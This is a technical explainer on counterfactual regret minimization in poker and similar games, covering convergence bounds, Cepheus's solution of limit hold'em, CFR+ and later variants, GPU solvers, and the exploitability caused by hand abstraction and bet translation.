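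In the second iteration player 1 never checks, but player 1's decision about calling still gets a full update, because its weight depends only on the deal and on player 2. If the weight included player 1's own moves, learning would stop at every decision that the current policy avoids. Player 2's decisions after a check do have weight zero, because player 1 always bets, so their regrets don't change in that iteration.

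The weights also carry information about hidden cards. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the decision depends on how often player 1 bets with the jack and how often with the king, and $P_{-i}^t(h)$ includes these frequencies. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, ran a different algorithm on Kuhn poker that treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely regardless of the betting. After 2,000 iterations, its exploitability was about 0.17 chips per hand, no better than at the start of the recorded run. Rawat links the failure to the missing weights, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

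### How fast the average improves

Combining the decomposition theorem with the bound for regret matching gives the convergence bound for CFR:

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\le\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

- $\Delta_i$ is the difference between player $i$'s highest and lowest possible payoff.
- $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of information sets at which player $i$ acts. It comes from adding up one regret bound per information set.
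- $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions available at any of them.
- $T$ is the number of iterations. Halving the bound takes four times as many.

In Kuhn poker, payoffs run from −2 to +2, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. The bound is therefore $4\cdot6\cdot\sqrt2/\sqrt T$, or about $34/\sqrt T$. After 2,000 iterations it guarantees exploitability of at most 0.76 chips per hand, which is nearly useless in a game where nobody can lose more than two chips. In Rawat's run of CFR, exploitability averaged over the seats was far lower than the bound, at 0.023 chips per hand after 100 iterations, 0.0065 after 1,000 and 0.0045 after 2,000.

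Part of the gap comes from treating every information set as if the players always reached it. In poker, chance deals only one hand at a time, so for any betting sequence the probabilities of a player's possible hands add up to one. Zinkevich and colleagues use this to replace the number of information sets with, roughly, the number of betting sequences. For Kuhn poker this lowers the bound to about $11/\sqrt T$. Adding cards to the deck would not raise the bound, though each iteration would take longer. Even the tighter bound is about fifty times the exploitability that Rawat measured. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that CFR and its variants often do much better in practice than their worst-case bounds.

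The first large test was a simplified version of limit Texas hold'em with 1.65 trillion positions, about a hundred times more than earlier methods had handled. To save time, Zinkevich and colleagues drew one random deal per iteration instead of going through every possible deal. After two billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, the exploitability within the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. They also solved three smaller versions and found that the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, as they had predicted from their analysis of random deals.

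### Why the latest policy keeps moving

Neller and Lanctot write that the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR is that the average policy converges, not the final one. A few more iterations of Kuhn poker show how the current policy behaves.

Player 2 does better against uniform play by calling a bet with the king or queen and folding the jack, so player 2's second policy does that. Player 1 now bets every hand. Betting the jack is always called and loses 2, while checking and then folding loses only 1. The regret for checking is 1/3, which raises its total from −0.125 to 0.208. The total for betting stays at 0.125, so in the third iteration player 1 bets the jack with probability 0.125/0.333 = 0.375. Player 2 still calls with both higher cards, so the total for betting turns negative, and in the fourth iteration player 1 never bets the jack. Over the four iterations, the probability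 of this bluff goes from 50% to 100% to 37.5% to zero.

The two policies keep changing in response to each other. Once player 1 stops bluffing, player 2 loses money by calling with the queen and gradually learns to fold it. When player 2 folds often enough, bluffing is profitable again. In equilibrium player 2 calls with the queen exactly one time in three, but regret matching produces that probability only when the positive totals for calling and folding are in the ratio 1 to 2, and nothing keeps them at that ratio. As long as player 1 bluffs slightly too often, the total for calling keeps rising relative to the total for folding, and player 2's calling rate can go well past one third before player 1 reacts.

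In the average, periods of calling too much offset periods of calling too little. The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium depends on this offsetting. It bounds a sum over all rounds, so any single round can be far off as long as the sum stays small.

*Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) shows that the latest policy of CFR can actually fail to converge, both with regret matching and with a common variant that resets negative totals to zero. The variant fails even in a game with three actions per player, according to *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026). Still, the latest policy is sometimes very good. Lee and colleagues mention that in limit Texas hold'em, the final policy of a faster version of CFR was better than the average policy.

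If the final policy reliably converged, there would be no need to keep an average, which takes a second table as large as the first. This would help even more when a neural network stores the policy, since there is usually no direct way to average networks. Lee and colleagues prove that the final policies of some other regret-minimizing algorithms do converge on game trees. The 2026 paper proves that the final policy of one modified version of regret matching converges to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game written as a table of payoffs, with an error that eventually shrinks at a geometric rate. Extending such results to CFR is harder. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) left that question open because the condition behind its proofs would have to be applied separately at every decision point.

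### What the algorithm needs

To compute a regret, CFR must calculate what would have happened if the player had taken a different action. This requires the rules of the game, the payoffs, the probabilities of chance events and the opponent's policy at every position that might have come up. All of this is available in self-play, because one program controls both sides and has access to both hands. Someone playing against a stranger sees only the actions the stranger takes, and often doesn't see the stranger's cards even at the end of the hand.

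The program must also be able to go through the whole game tree many times, or sample from it so that its regret estimates are correct on average. The decomposition theorem assumes perfect recall, and the step from low regret to equilibrium requires two players with exactly opposed interests.

Memory is the hardest of these requirements to meet in a large game. The basic algorithm stores two numbers for every action at every information set, one for the regret and one for the average policy. That makes 48 numbers in Kuhn poker. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 523 terabytes for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹³ information sets.

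## How was limit hold'em solved, and what stops larger games?

Two-player limit Texas hold'em was hard to solve mainly because CFR needed 523 terabytes of storage. In 2013 the exact computation still seemed infeasible on ordinary hardware. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues presented Cepheus, a program with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). The best earlier program, from 2012, had an exploitability of 37 mbb/g, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

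### How large the game is

Published figures for the size of limit hold'em differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because they count different things. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns over three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each deal. Each round allows at most four bets.

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, multiplies the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision by the number of ways to deal the cards. The last round has 5,670 such sequences and accounts for over 99% of each total:

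| What is counted | Deals by the last round | Total over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, with both hands visible | 5.56 × 10¹³ | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ |
| Information sets, with only one player's hand visible | 5.62 × 10¹⁰ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ |
| Information sets after merging equivalent suits | 2.43 × 10⁹ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |

Merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits loses no strategic information, because no suit outranks another in poker. The merged game has 3.59 × 10¹³ actions across all its information sets, and storing two eight-byte numbers for each action takes 523 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues start from 262 terabytes because they assume four-byte numbers.

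### Sixty-eight days on 4,800 processors

To make the data fit, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, multiplied each number by a scaling factor and truncated it to an integer, which discards precision the solution doesn't need. They then sorted the hands so that similar ones were next to each other, predicted each value from the ones before it, and stored only the prediction errors, which compress well because they are mostly small. This reduced storage to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of a cluster.

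The scaling factor had to be chosen carefully. In trials on Rhode Island hold'em, exploitability did not fall to 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations with the four coarsest of eleven settings.

The cluster had 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The team cut the game tree after the second betting round, which left 110,565 separate subgames. One machine handled the start of the game and sent the others the probability of reaching each subgame with each hand. The other machines updated the regrets in their subgames and sent back counterfactual values. This exchange took only about a gigabyte of traffic in each direction per iteration. An iteration lasted 61 minutes on average, and the full run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days, or 900 years of work for a single core.

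The solution also bounds the value of the game, proving that the dealer has an advantage. Cepheus's policy as dealer wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent, and its policy in the other seat limits any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g on average. Players have long disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by just calling. Cepheus does so 0.06% of the time and otherwise raises or folds, although a different equilibrium might play differently.

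### What "essentially weakly solved" means

A game is weakly solved when someone has found a policy for each player that earns at least the game's value from the starting position. A strong solution does this from every legal position. Bowling and colleagues point out that the idea of a strong solution does not carry over to games with hidden information, where a position in the middle of the game has no unique value.

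"Essentially" refers to the remaining 0.986 mbb/g. Imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is 61.3 million hands. This person plays a perfect best response to Cepheus throughout and never makes a mistake. Luck still moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation). The smallest edge that would show up at 95% confidence is

$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\cdot12\cdot365\cdot70}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds per hand}$$

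or about 1 mbb/g, and Cepheus is just below it. After this lifetime of play, the perfect opponent would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. Roughly one time in sixteen, they would be behind.

This is a sensible place to stop for a card game, but the threshold depends on how hard luck makes it to detect a flaw. In a game with twice the standard deviation per hand, a policy twice as exploitable would pass. An opponent who played a hundred times as many hands could detect an edge a tenth as large, and software can play far more hands than a person. An opponent playing the best response has an edge from the first hand, even if the results never prove it.

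### What CFR+ changed

Compression solved the storage problem, but ordinary CFR would still have taken too long. Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014. Its most important change is to reset negative regret totals to zero after every iteration:

$$Q^{t}(a)=\max\big(Q^{t-1}(a)+r^{t}(a),\,0\big)$$

The next policy is proportional to these totals. Suppose an action has an accumulated regret of −50 and then gains 1 per round. Regret matching gives it zero probability for another 50 rounds, while CFR+ gives it positive probability after one.

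The effect appears in the Kuhn poker run from the previous section, where player 1 bluffed with the jack 37.5% of the time in the third iteration. If we first reset the negative total for checking to zero, the same update gives 0.125/(0.125 + 0.333), or 27%, which is within the equilibrium range.

CFR+ makes three other changes. It weights iteration $t$ by $t$ in the average policy, so the poor early policies count for little. It updates the players in turn. It also goes through the whole tree on every iteration, whereas many CFR programs sample parts of it.

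Tammelin and colleagues prove that the new rule has the same worst-case regret bound as regret matching. The sum-of-squares argument still works, because resetting a negative total to zero doesn't increase the sum of the squares of the positive totals, and the new totals are never lower than the true regrets. In practice, CFR+ converges much faster than CFR. On random games with 1,000 options per player, CFR needed 510 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ needed 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, and CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

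A partial explanation is that the new rule also keeps regret low against a rival who may switch actions a few times during the run, whereas regret matching can do very badly against a rival who switches just once. This seems relevant because the best action in self-play keeps changing as the opponent learns.

Cepheus plays the final policy of its run. The convergence proof does not cover this policy, and the previous section described a small game where this kind of final policy fails to converge. The guarantee instead comes from computing a best response to the finished policy and measuring how much that response won. The team also computed an average policy, which made the run longer than necessary, but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

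### Discounting, prediction and sampling

Later variants of CFR mostly change how quickly it discounts regrets from earlier iterations. Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019, multiplies positive regret totals by $t^{\alpha}/(t^{\alpha}+1)$ and negative ones by $t^{\beta}/(t^{\beta}+1)$ at each iteration. With the usual settings, $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=0$, a positive total loses half its size in the first iteration but only a thousandth in the hundredth, while a negative total halves every time. CFR+ is the extreme case in which positive totals are never discounted and negative ones are reset to zero immediately. The discounted version needs no extra table, and according to Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, it consistently beats CFR+ in practice when later policies are given even more weight.

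Predictive CFR+ predicts the next round's regrets before choosing a policy. It usually predicts that they will match the last round's, which in effect counts the latest regrets twice. Kim and Sandholm describe Predictive CFR+ as the strongest variant in most applications. The solver must also store the last round's values, which takes some additional memory.

Monte Carlo CFR instead samples deals or actions and updates only the information sets it visits. Each iteration can take a tiny fraction of the time, but the estimates are noisy and the solver needs many more iterations. Sampling also doesn't make the tables any smaller. Bowling and colleagues found that CFR+ needed considerably less computation than the best sampling methods. Its full passes also suited their compression, because a program that goes through the data in order can unpack each block once, update everything in it and pack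 it again. Sampling would lose this advantage because it visits the data in random order.

### Faster hardware

CFR was slow to benefit from graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A program that walks through a game tree node by node offers few chances to do this. Kim and Sandholm rewrote the algorithm as matrix operations. Each matrix holds all the links between two neighboring levels of the tree, and multiplying by it moves every probability down a level or every payoff up one.

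On the largest test game, a version of Battleship with 52 million nodes, an iteration took 22 milliseconds on the GPU and 90 seconds with the C++ code in OpenSpiel, a widely used research library. On Kuhn poker, the GPU was about 360 times slower than the OpenSpiel code because starting each operation took longer than the arithmetic.

OpenSpiel is easy to outperform, however. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) write that the matrix version is much slower than the best single-threaded code. Their own solver is designed to run during a game of no-limit hold'em, when a player has only seconds to decide. It splits the work by information set and by tree node across five threads, while a GPU runs a neural network that estimates payoffs where the tree has been cut short. After the first betting round, this was 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than one thread.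 On a desktop machine, each iteration took 47 to 54 milliseconds on a tree with over a billion positions, which allows about a hundred iterations in five seconds.

Li and Huang's later paper, *GPU-CFR* (September 2026), takes the GPU approach further. They observe that only the numbers change from one iteration to the next, so a program can work out the sequence of operations in advance and replay it. Their program ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's code on the same GPU.

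None of this makes far larger games solvable, as Kim and Sandholm acknowledge about their own method, GPU-CFR. It uses about 570 bytes per tree node, so limit hold'em would take around 180 million terabytes. Cepheus used only 11 terabytes by exploiting the structure of poker and compressing the remaining data.

### Update rules written by a language model

Researchers chose the discounts and weights in these variants largely by intuition and trial and error. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, instead used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. It started from CFR+ and could change how the algorithm accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies. It scored each version by the exploitability of the resulting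 policies in four small training games.

The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games when compared with seven human-designed variants. Fourteen of those games had played no part in the search. The researchers then removed one component at a time. The table converts their logarithmic scores into the typical factor by which exploitability rose:

| Component removed | Training games | Held-out games |
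|---|---|---|
| No averaging during the first 500 iterations | 180,000 | 100 |
| Different discounts for positive and negative regret | 16,000 | 12 |
| Prediction of the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Extra weight for some new regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Discounts that adapt to how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.07 |

The first three components of VAD-CFR generalized. The adaptive discounts, which gave the algorithm its name ("volatility-adaptive discounted"), made almost no difference outside the training games. WOP-CFR, a simplified version with only the first three components, had about 24% lower exploitability than VAD-CFR on the held-out games but did worse on the training games.

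Two of the three components that generalized are refinements of human ideas. VAD-CFR's treatment of negative regret is also less radical than the paper suggests. It keeps half of a negative total at first and a third by iteration 1,000, while standard discounted CFR always keeps half. The 500-iteration delay before averaging is more distinctive, but it is exactly half the length of each test, so the best delay for a run of a different length could be quite different.

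Each of the very large factors for the training games is based on the middle two of four results. Li and colleagues also report only one run of the search, have no proof that the new algorithms converge, and tested only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. Limit hold'em has about 40 million times that number, even after merging information sets that differ only by a swap of suits.

### Why larger games remain out of reach

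No-limit hold'em uses the same cards as limit hold'em, but players can bet almost any amount up to all their chips. The table gives sizes for the version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2010, where each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds. It also includes Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. DeepMind researchers published the Stratego figure in 2022 with their program DeepNash.

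| Game | Positions | Information sets | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | yes, to 0.986 mbb/g |
| No-limit hold'em | about 10¹⁶⁴ | about 10¹⁶¹ | no |
| Stratego | about 10⁵³⁵ | no standard count | no |

Limit and no-limit hold'em differ only in their betting. Limit hold'em has 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision, while no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁵⁰. The no-limit sequences were too many to list, so Johanson counted them by tracking how many lead to each combination of remaining money and current bet, which largely determine the legal actions.

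A complete table for no-limit hold'em would take too much memory to store. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ information sets, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Cepheus's compression reduced storage by a factor of 24, but the same reduction here would only lower the exponent from 161 to about 160.

Computing time would become a problem long before games reached that size. A full iteration has to visit every information set, so a game a thousand times larger than limit hold'em would take Cepheus's cluster nearly 190 years, even if it needed no more iterations than limit hold'em did. Better update rules reduce the number of iterations and GPUs shorten each one, but both help most with games that already fit in memory.

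Measuring a policy's exploitability is a separate difficulty, because it requires computing a best response to the policy. Researchers long thought this was infeasible even for limit hold'em, until a 2011 method made it practical, partly by going through the opponent's hands in order of strength at a showdown instead of comparing every pair. But the calculation needs the policy's probabilities throughout the game. PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003, takes so long to choose an action that Bowling and colleagues could not measure its exploitability. In Stratego, the opponent's pieces can start in about 10³³ different arrangements, while a poker opponent has at most 1,225 possible hands.

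No result comparable to Cepheus's seems to exist for no-limit hold'em at the stack sizes people normally play. *GPU-CFR* still describes limit hold'em as the essentially solved game and tests no-limit hold'em only on late parts of a hand. Programs that play the full no-limit game start from a much smaller version that merges similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes.

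## What errors come from solving a simplified game?

Researchers call the smaller version of a game an abstraction. They solve it with CFR, then use the resulting policy in the full game. According to Schmid, this was the leading approach to large games of hidden information for a very long time. But low exploitability in the abstraction doesn't guarantee low exploitability in the full game, where opponents can be dealt hands and make bets that the abstraction doesn't represent.

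### Merging hands and dropping bet sizes

There are two ways to shrink a game. Information abstraction merges information sets, so the player has to act the same way with every hand in a group, or bucket. Action abstraction removes legal moves, usually by allowing only a few bet sizes.

Merging is lossless if an equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full game. For example, merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits reduces the 1,326 private hands in hold'em to 169 before any shared cards appear. But *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) notes that lossless merging often leaves a game too large to solve. Programs for such games therefore also merge hands that a perfect player would treat differently.

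*Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) describes a typical no-limit program. The program has 169 buckets in the first betting round and 64 in the second, and it splits each bucket into eight in both the third and fourth rounds. It sorts hands into these buckets by the square of their chance of winning, averaged over the cards still to come. A plain average would put two hands that each win half the time in the same bucket, even if they call for different play. For example, one hand may have a 50% chance whatever card comes next, which gives an average square of 0.25, while the other will become a certain winner or a certain loser, which gives an average square of 0.5.

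When the second round begins, the program also discards the first-round bucket, which breaks the perfect recall that CFR's guarantee depends on. Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues (2009) found in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* that discarding the bucket can be worthwhile despite losing the guarantee, because it frees memory for a finer description of the current hand.

The program allows only four betting actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything (all-in). Choosing the bet sizes is a circular problem, as Brown and Sandholm (2015) point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*. It is hard to know which actions matter without solving the game, and the game is too large to solve without first dropping actions.

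### Translating an unlisted bet

During play, the program can look up the bucket for its cards in a table. Bets are harder to handle because the opponent can choose any amount, including amounts not in the abstract game. The program has to translate each of these into a bet that the abstract game includes. A language model's defence computed against a fixed list of attack categories would face the same problem with unlisted attacks.

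The usual method in 2009 was hard translation, which always picks the listed bet closest in ratio to the real one. The boundary between two listed bets $b_1$ and $b_2$ is $\sqrt{b_1b_2}$. Suppose two players each start with $1,000 and put in $10. A pot-size bet is $20 and an all-in bet is $990, so the boundary between them is about $141. If a check counts as a bet of $1, the boundary between a check and a pot-size bet is about $4.50. The program therefore responds to every bet from $5 to $140 as if it were $20.

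A simple case shows what this can cost. Suppose only one bet remains, and the bettor has a hopeless hand that loses whenever the defender continues. Let the pot be 1 and the bet $b$. If the defender continues with probability $c$, the bluff earns

$$(1-c)\cdot1-c\cdot b$$

This is zero when $c=1/(1+b)$. The defender should therefore continue half the time against a pot-size bet and two thirds of the time against a half-pot bet. A program that treats the half-pot bet as pot-size continues only half the time, and the bluff earns

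$$\tfrac12\cdot1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$$

of the pot. The opponent can do the reverse with a hand that is sure to win. A bet of one and a half times the pot should get called 40% of the time, for an average of 0.6 pots on top of the existing pot. If the program treats it as pot-size and calls half the time, it earns 0.75.

To exploit this, an opponent needs to know only which bets the program treats alike, not the program's policy. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that could estimate these groupings accurately within 100 hands. They also built an opponent that ignored its own cards. It checked or called until the second round, then made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-size, provided the program had not bet first. In the third round it made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. By then the pot was much larger than the program's translated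 version of it, so the program folded too often. This opponent won $27.01 per hand, or 13.5 big blinds. In the previous year's no-limit competition, the winner used hard translation and beat the runner-up by $0.22 per hand.

Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing between the two neighboring listed bets at random instead. Under this rule, called soft translation, a real bet $b$ counts as the smaller listed bet $b_1$ with probability

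$$\frac{b_1(b_2-b)}{b_1(b_2-b)+b(b-b_1)}$$

In the earlier example, a $40 bet counts as $20 with probability 96% and as all-in with probability 4%. When the same abstract policy used soft translation, the card-blind opponent lost $5.66 per hand. In a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em with a $1 ante, where exact best responses can be computed, soft translation lowered exploitability in both seats for all eight betting abstractions tested, but the improvement was sometimes small. With only pot-size and all-in bets, exploitability fell from $1.44 to $0.92 per hand in one seat and from $1.04 to $0.93 in the other.

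In 2013, Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, showed that the earlier translation rules were highly exploitable and proposed another, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. For a bet of $x$ pots between listed sizes $A$ and $B$, the probability of treating it as $A$ is

$$\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

With this rule, a defender who continues at the correct rates for $A$ and $B$ also continues at the correct average rate for $x$. The defender treats a half-pot bet as a check one time in three and as a pot-size bet two times in three. Since the defender never folds to a check, it continues with probability $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$, so the bluffer no longer makes a quarter-pot profit. This calculation is exact only for the simple case with one bet left, because earlier in a hand the translated pot size also affects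 every later decision.

### Why a finer abstraction can be worse

In most years, the team that solved the largest abstract game won the competition, which supported the assumption that a larger abstract game produces a better policy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this assumption in limit Leduc hold'em, where they could measure exploitability exactly. They varied which private cards each player could tell apart, solved each abstract game, and measured player 1's exploitability in the full game. In the table, "everything" means the player sees the full game. All other players learn only whether the shared card pairs their own. Exploitability is in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

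| Player 1 can tell apart | Player 2 can tell apart | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| no private cards | no private cards | 755.8 |
| king from the rest | king from the rest | 272.2 |
| jack, queen and king | jack, queen and king | 359.9 |
| everything | jack, queen and king | 491.0 |
| everything | no private cards | 459.5 |
| no private cards | everything | 219.3 |
| king from the rest | everything | 69.0 |
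| jack, queen and king | everything | 55.2 |

When both players can also tell the jack from the queen, exploitability rises from 272.2 to 359.9. If player 1 then sees everything, it rises to 491.0. Adding bet sizes can also raise exploitability. In the no-limit version, a policy from a game with only all-in bets has an exploitability of 238.0. This rises to 373.3 when both players can also bet the pot, but falls to 94.0 with four bet sizes. More detail therefore sometimes lowers exploitability, but not reliably.

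Waugh and colleagues explain the problem with a small table game. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses one of four options, and the numbers are the row player's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's maximin policy is to choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees about 5.33. Suppose the abstraction includes only columns a and b. Any policy that chooses B at least 5/8 of the time is an equilibrium policy in this abstraction, and in the full game these policies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33. Adding column c makes the abstraction finer. Column c is bad for a row player who chooses B, so the only equilibrium policy now chooses B with probability 6/11. But the abstraction still lacks column d, which is bad for a row player who chooses A, so the new policy guarantees only 3.27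 in the full game, less than any equilibrium policy from the coarser abstraction.

Giving the row player more options in the simplified game can also lead to a worse choice for the full game. If only B and c are available, the row player has to choose B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If A is also available, the row player switches to it because it wins 8 against c, even though A guarantees nothing in the full game.

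A policy computed in a simplified game can overfit by exploiting limitations that only the abstract opponent has. In the Leduc results, player 1's policy had an exploitability of 459.5 when player 1 could distinguish all the cards but the policy came from a game against an opponent who could not tell private cards apart. With the roles reversed, player 1 could not tell a king from a jack before the shared card appeared, while the opponent could distinguish all the cards, and the policy's exploitability was only 219.3. More iterations would not fix the overfitting, because these policies were already almost exact equilibria of their abstract games.

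These errors arise partly because an abstract game can have many equilibria, some more exploitable than others. When player 1 saw everything and player 2 could tell only the jack from the other ranks, the solver happened to find a policy with an exploitability of 345.7, while the best equilibrium policy of the same abstract game had 232.9. But even with the best equilibrium, a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable policy. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the best equilibrium policy had an exploitability of 357.7, compared with 272.2 from the coarser game.

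### When error bounds exist

Waugh and colleagues prove that refining player 1's abstraction can't make the policy more exploitable if player 2 has the full game. Let $\Pi_{\text{fine}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{coarse}}$ be the sets of policies that player 1 can express in the two abstractions. A finer abstraction still allows every coarse policy, so

$$\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi_{\text{fine}}}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi_{\text{coarse}}}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

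Both minimums are over every policy player 2 has in the real game, so each side is a true worst case. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) adds that the solution is then the least exploitable policy player 1's abstraction can express. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a version for poker-like games in which only the cards are abstracted. However, a solver has to represent one player's entire side of the full game, which is impossible for no-limit hold'em.

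When the abstraction restricts both players, bounding the error requires assumptions about how closely the abstract game matches the real one. In the simplest case, all policies remain available and the expected payoff for every pair of policies changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The value of the abstract game is then at least $v-\varepsilon$. Player 1's abstract maximin policy guarantees that value in the abstract game, and its guarantee drops by at most $\varepsilon$ in the real game, to no less than $v-2\varepsilon$.

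Real abstractions also remove policies, which makes bounds harder to prove. For a long time, no lossy method for general games of hidden information had a bound. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018), Kroer and Sandholm generalized the bounds that eventually followed and proved the first ones for policies that are only approximate equilibria of the abstract game, which are usually all a solver can find. They also gave counterexamples showing that assumptions of this kind are necessary in some games. In *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, they studied replacing a continuous range of actions, such as bet sizes, with a few values.

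Such bounds probably won't be reassuring for poker if they depend on the largest difference between merged outcomes. An opponent's hand can rank between two hands in the same bucket, so that one wins and the other loses, and their outcomes then differ by the whole pot.

### How much competition programs could lose

Leduc hold'em is tiny, so these results left open how exploitable the leading no-limit programs were. Computing an exact best response to them is infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead measured how much a simpler opponent could win. Their method, local best response, works as follows:

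1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every private hand the program could hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply each hand's probability by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. When it is time to act, estimate what each available action would earn and choose the best one. The estimate assumes that the program may fold immediately, but that otherwise nobody bets again.

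For a bet of $a$ into a pot of $p$, when there is no earlier bet to match, the estimate in the third step is

$$f\,p+(1-f)\big[w(p+a)-(1-w)a\big]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w$ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The method needs the program's probabilities for every hand it might hold, but it uses no card abstraction. It plays by the normal rules, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response. They are therefore a lower bound on what the program could lose.

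Lisý and Bowling first tested local best response on a program that always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response waits for the last card and goes all-in whenever it is ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 because it bet too early. When it had to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

They then tested four programs that had played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Hyperborean 2013 and 2014 came from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in 2016. All four used CFR on an abstract game and translation during play. The table shows local best response's winnings in mbb/g with different sets of allowed actions:

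| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-size and all-in bets in the last two rounds | 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

A program that always folds loses 750 mbb/g, since it gives up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Against its worst-case opponent, each of the four programs tested could lose more than 3,180 mbb/g, with 97.5% confidence, which is over four times as much. Yet less than 24 mbb/g had separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

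Most of the losses appear to come from merging hands. The losses in the middle column involve little or no translation, because pot-size and all-in bets are almost always in these programs' abstract games. For Hyperborean 2014, going beyond the listed bets did not increase the losses.

Removing bet sizes also makes a policy easier to exploit. Lisý and Bowling tested a fifth policy that didn't merge any hands but allowed only pot-size and all-in bets, with stacks of 100 big blinds. An opponent limited to the same bets could gain at most 90 mbb/g. Local best response, when allowed 56 bet sizes, won 2,403 mbb/g if the policy used hard translation and about 1,981 if it used soft translation.

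The fifth policy also showed that local best response can lose to an exploitable policy. When local best response could use only the listed bets, it lost 536 mbb/g, although a true best response would have won 90. A large win for local best response still proves that a policy is exploitable, but its failure to beat DeepStack, a 2017 program that recomputes its policy during play, does not prove that DeepStack is safe.

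### Better ways to group hands

Two recent methods try to reduce the error from merging hands. Neither changes how a program handles unlisted bets.

Fu and colleagues replace hard boundaries between buckets with weights in a method called Embedding CFR (November 2025). It stores a small number of shared policies, called advisors, and each hand plays a weighted average of them:

$$\pi(a\mid I)=\sum_p\phi_{p,I}\,\pi_p(a)$$

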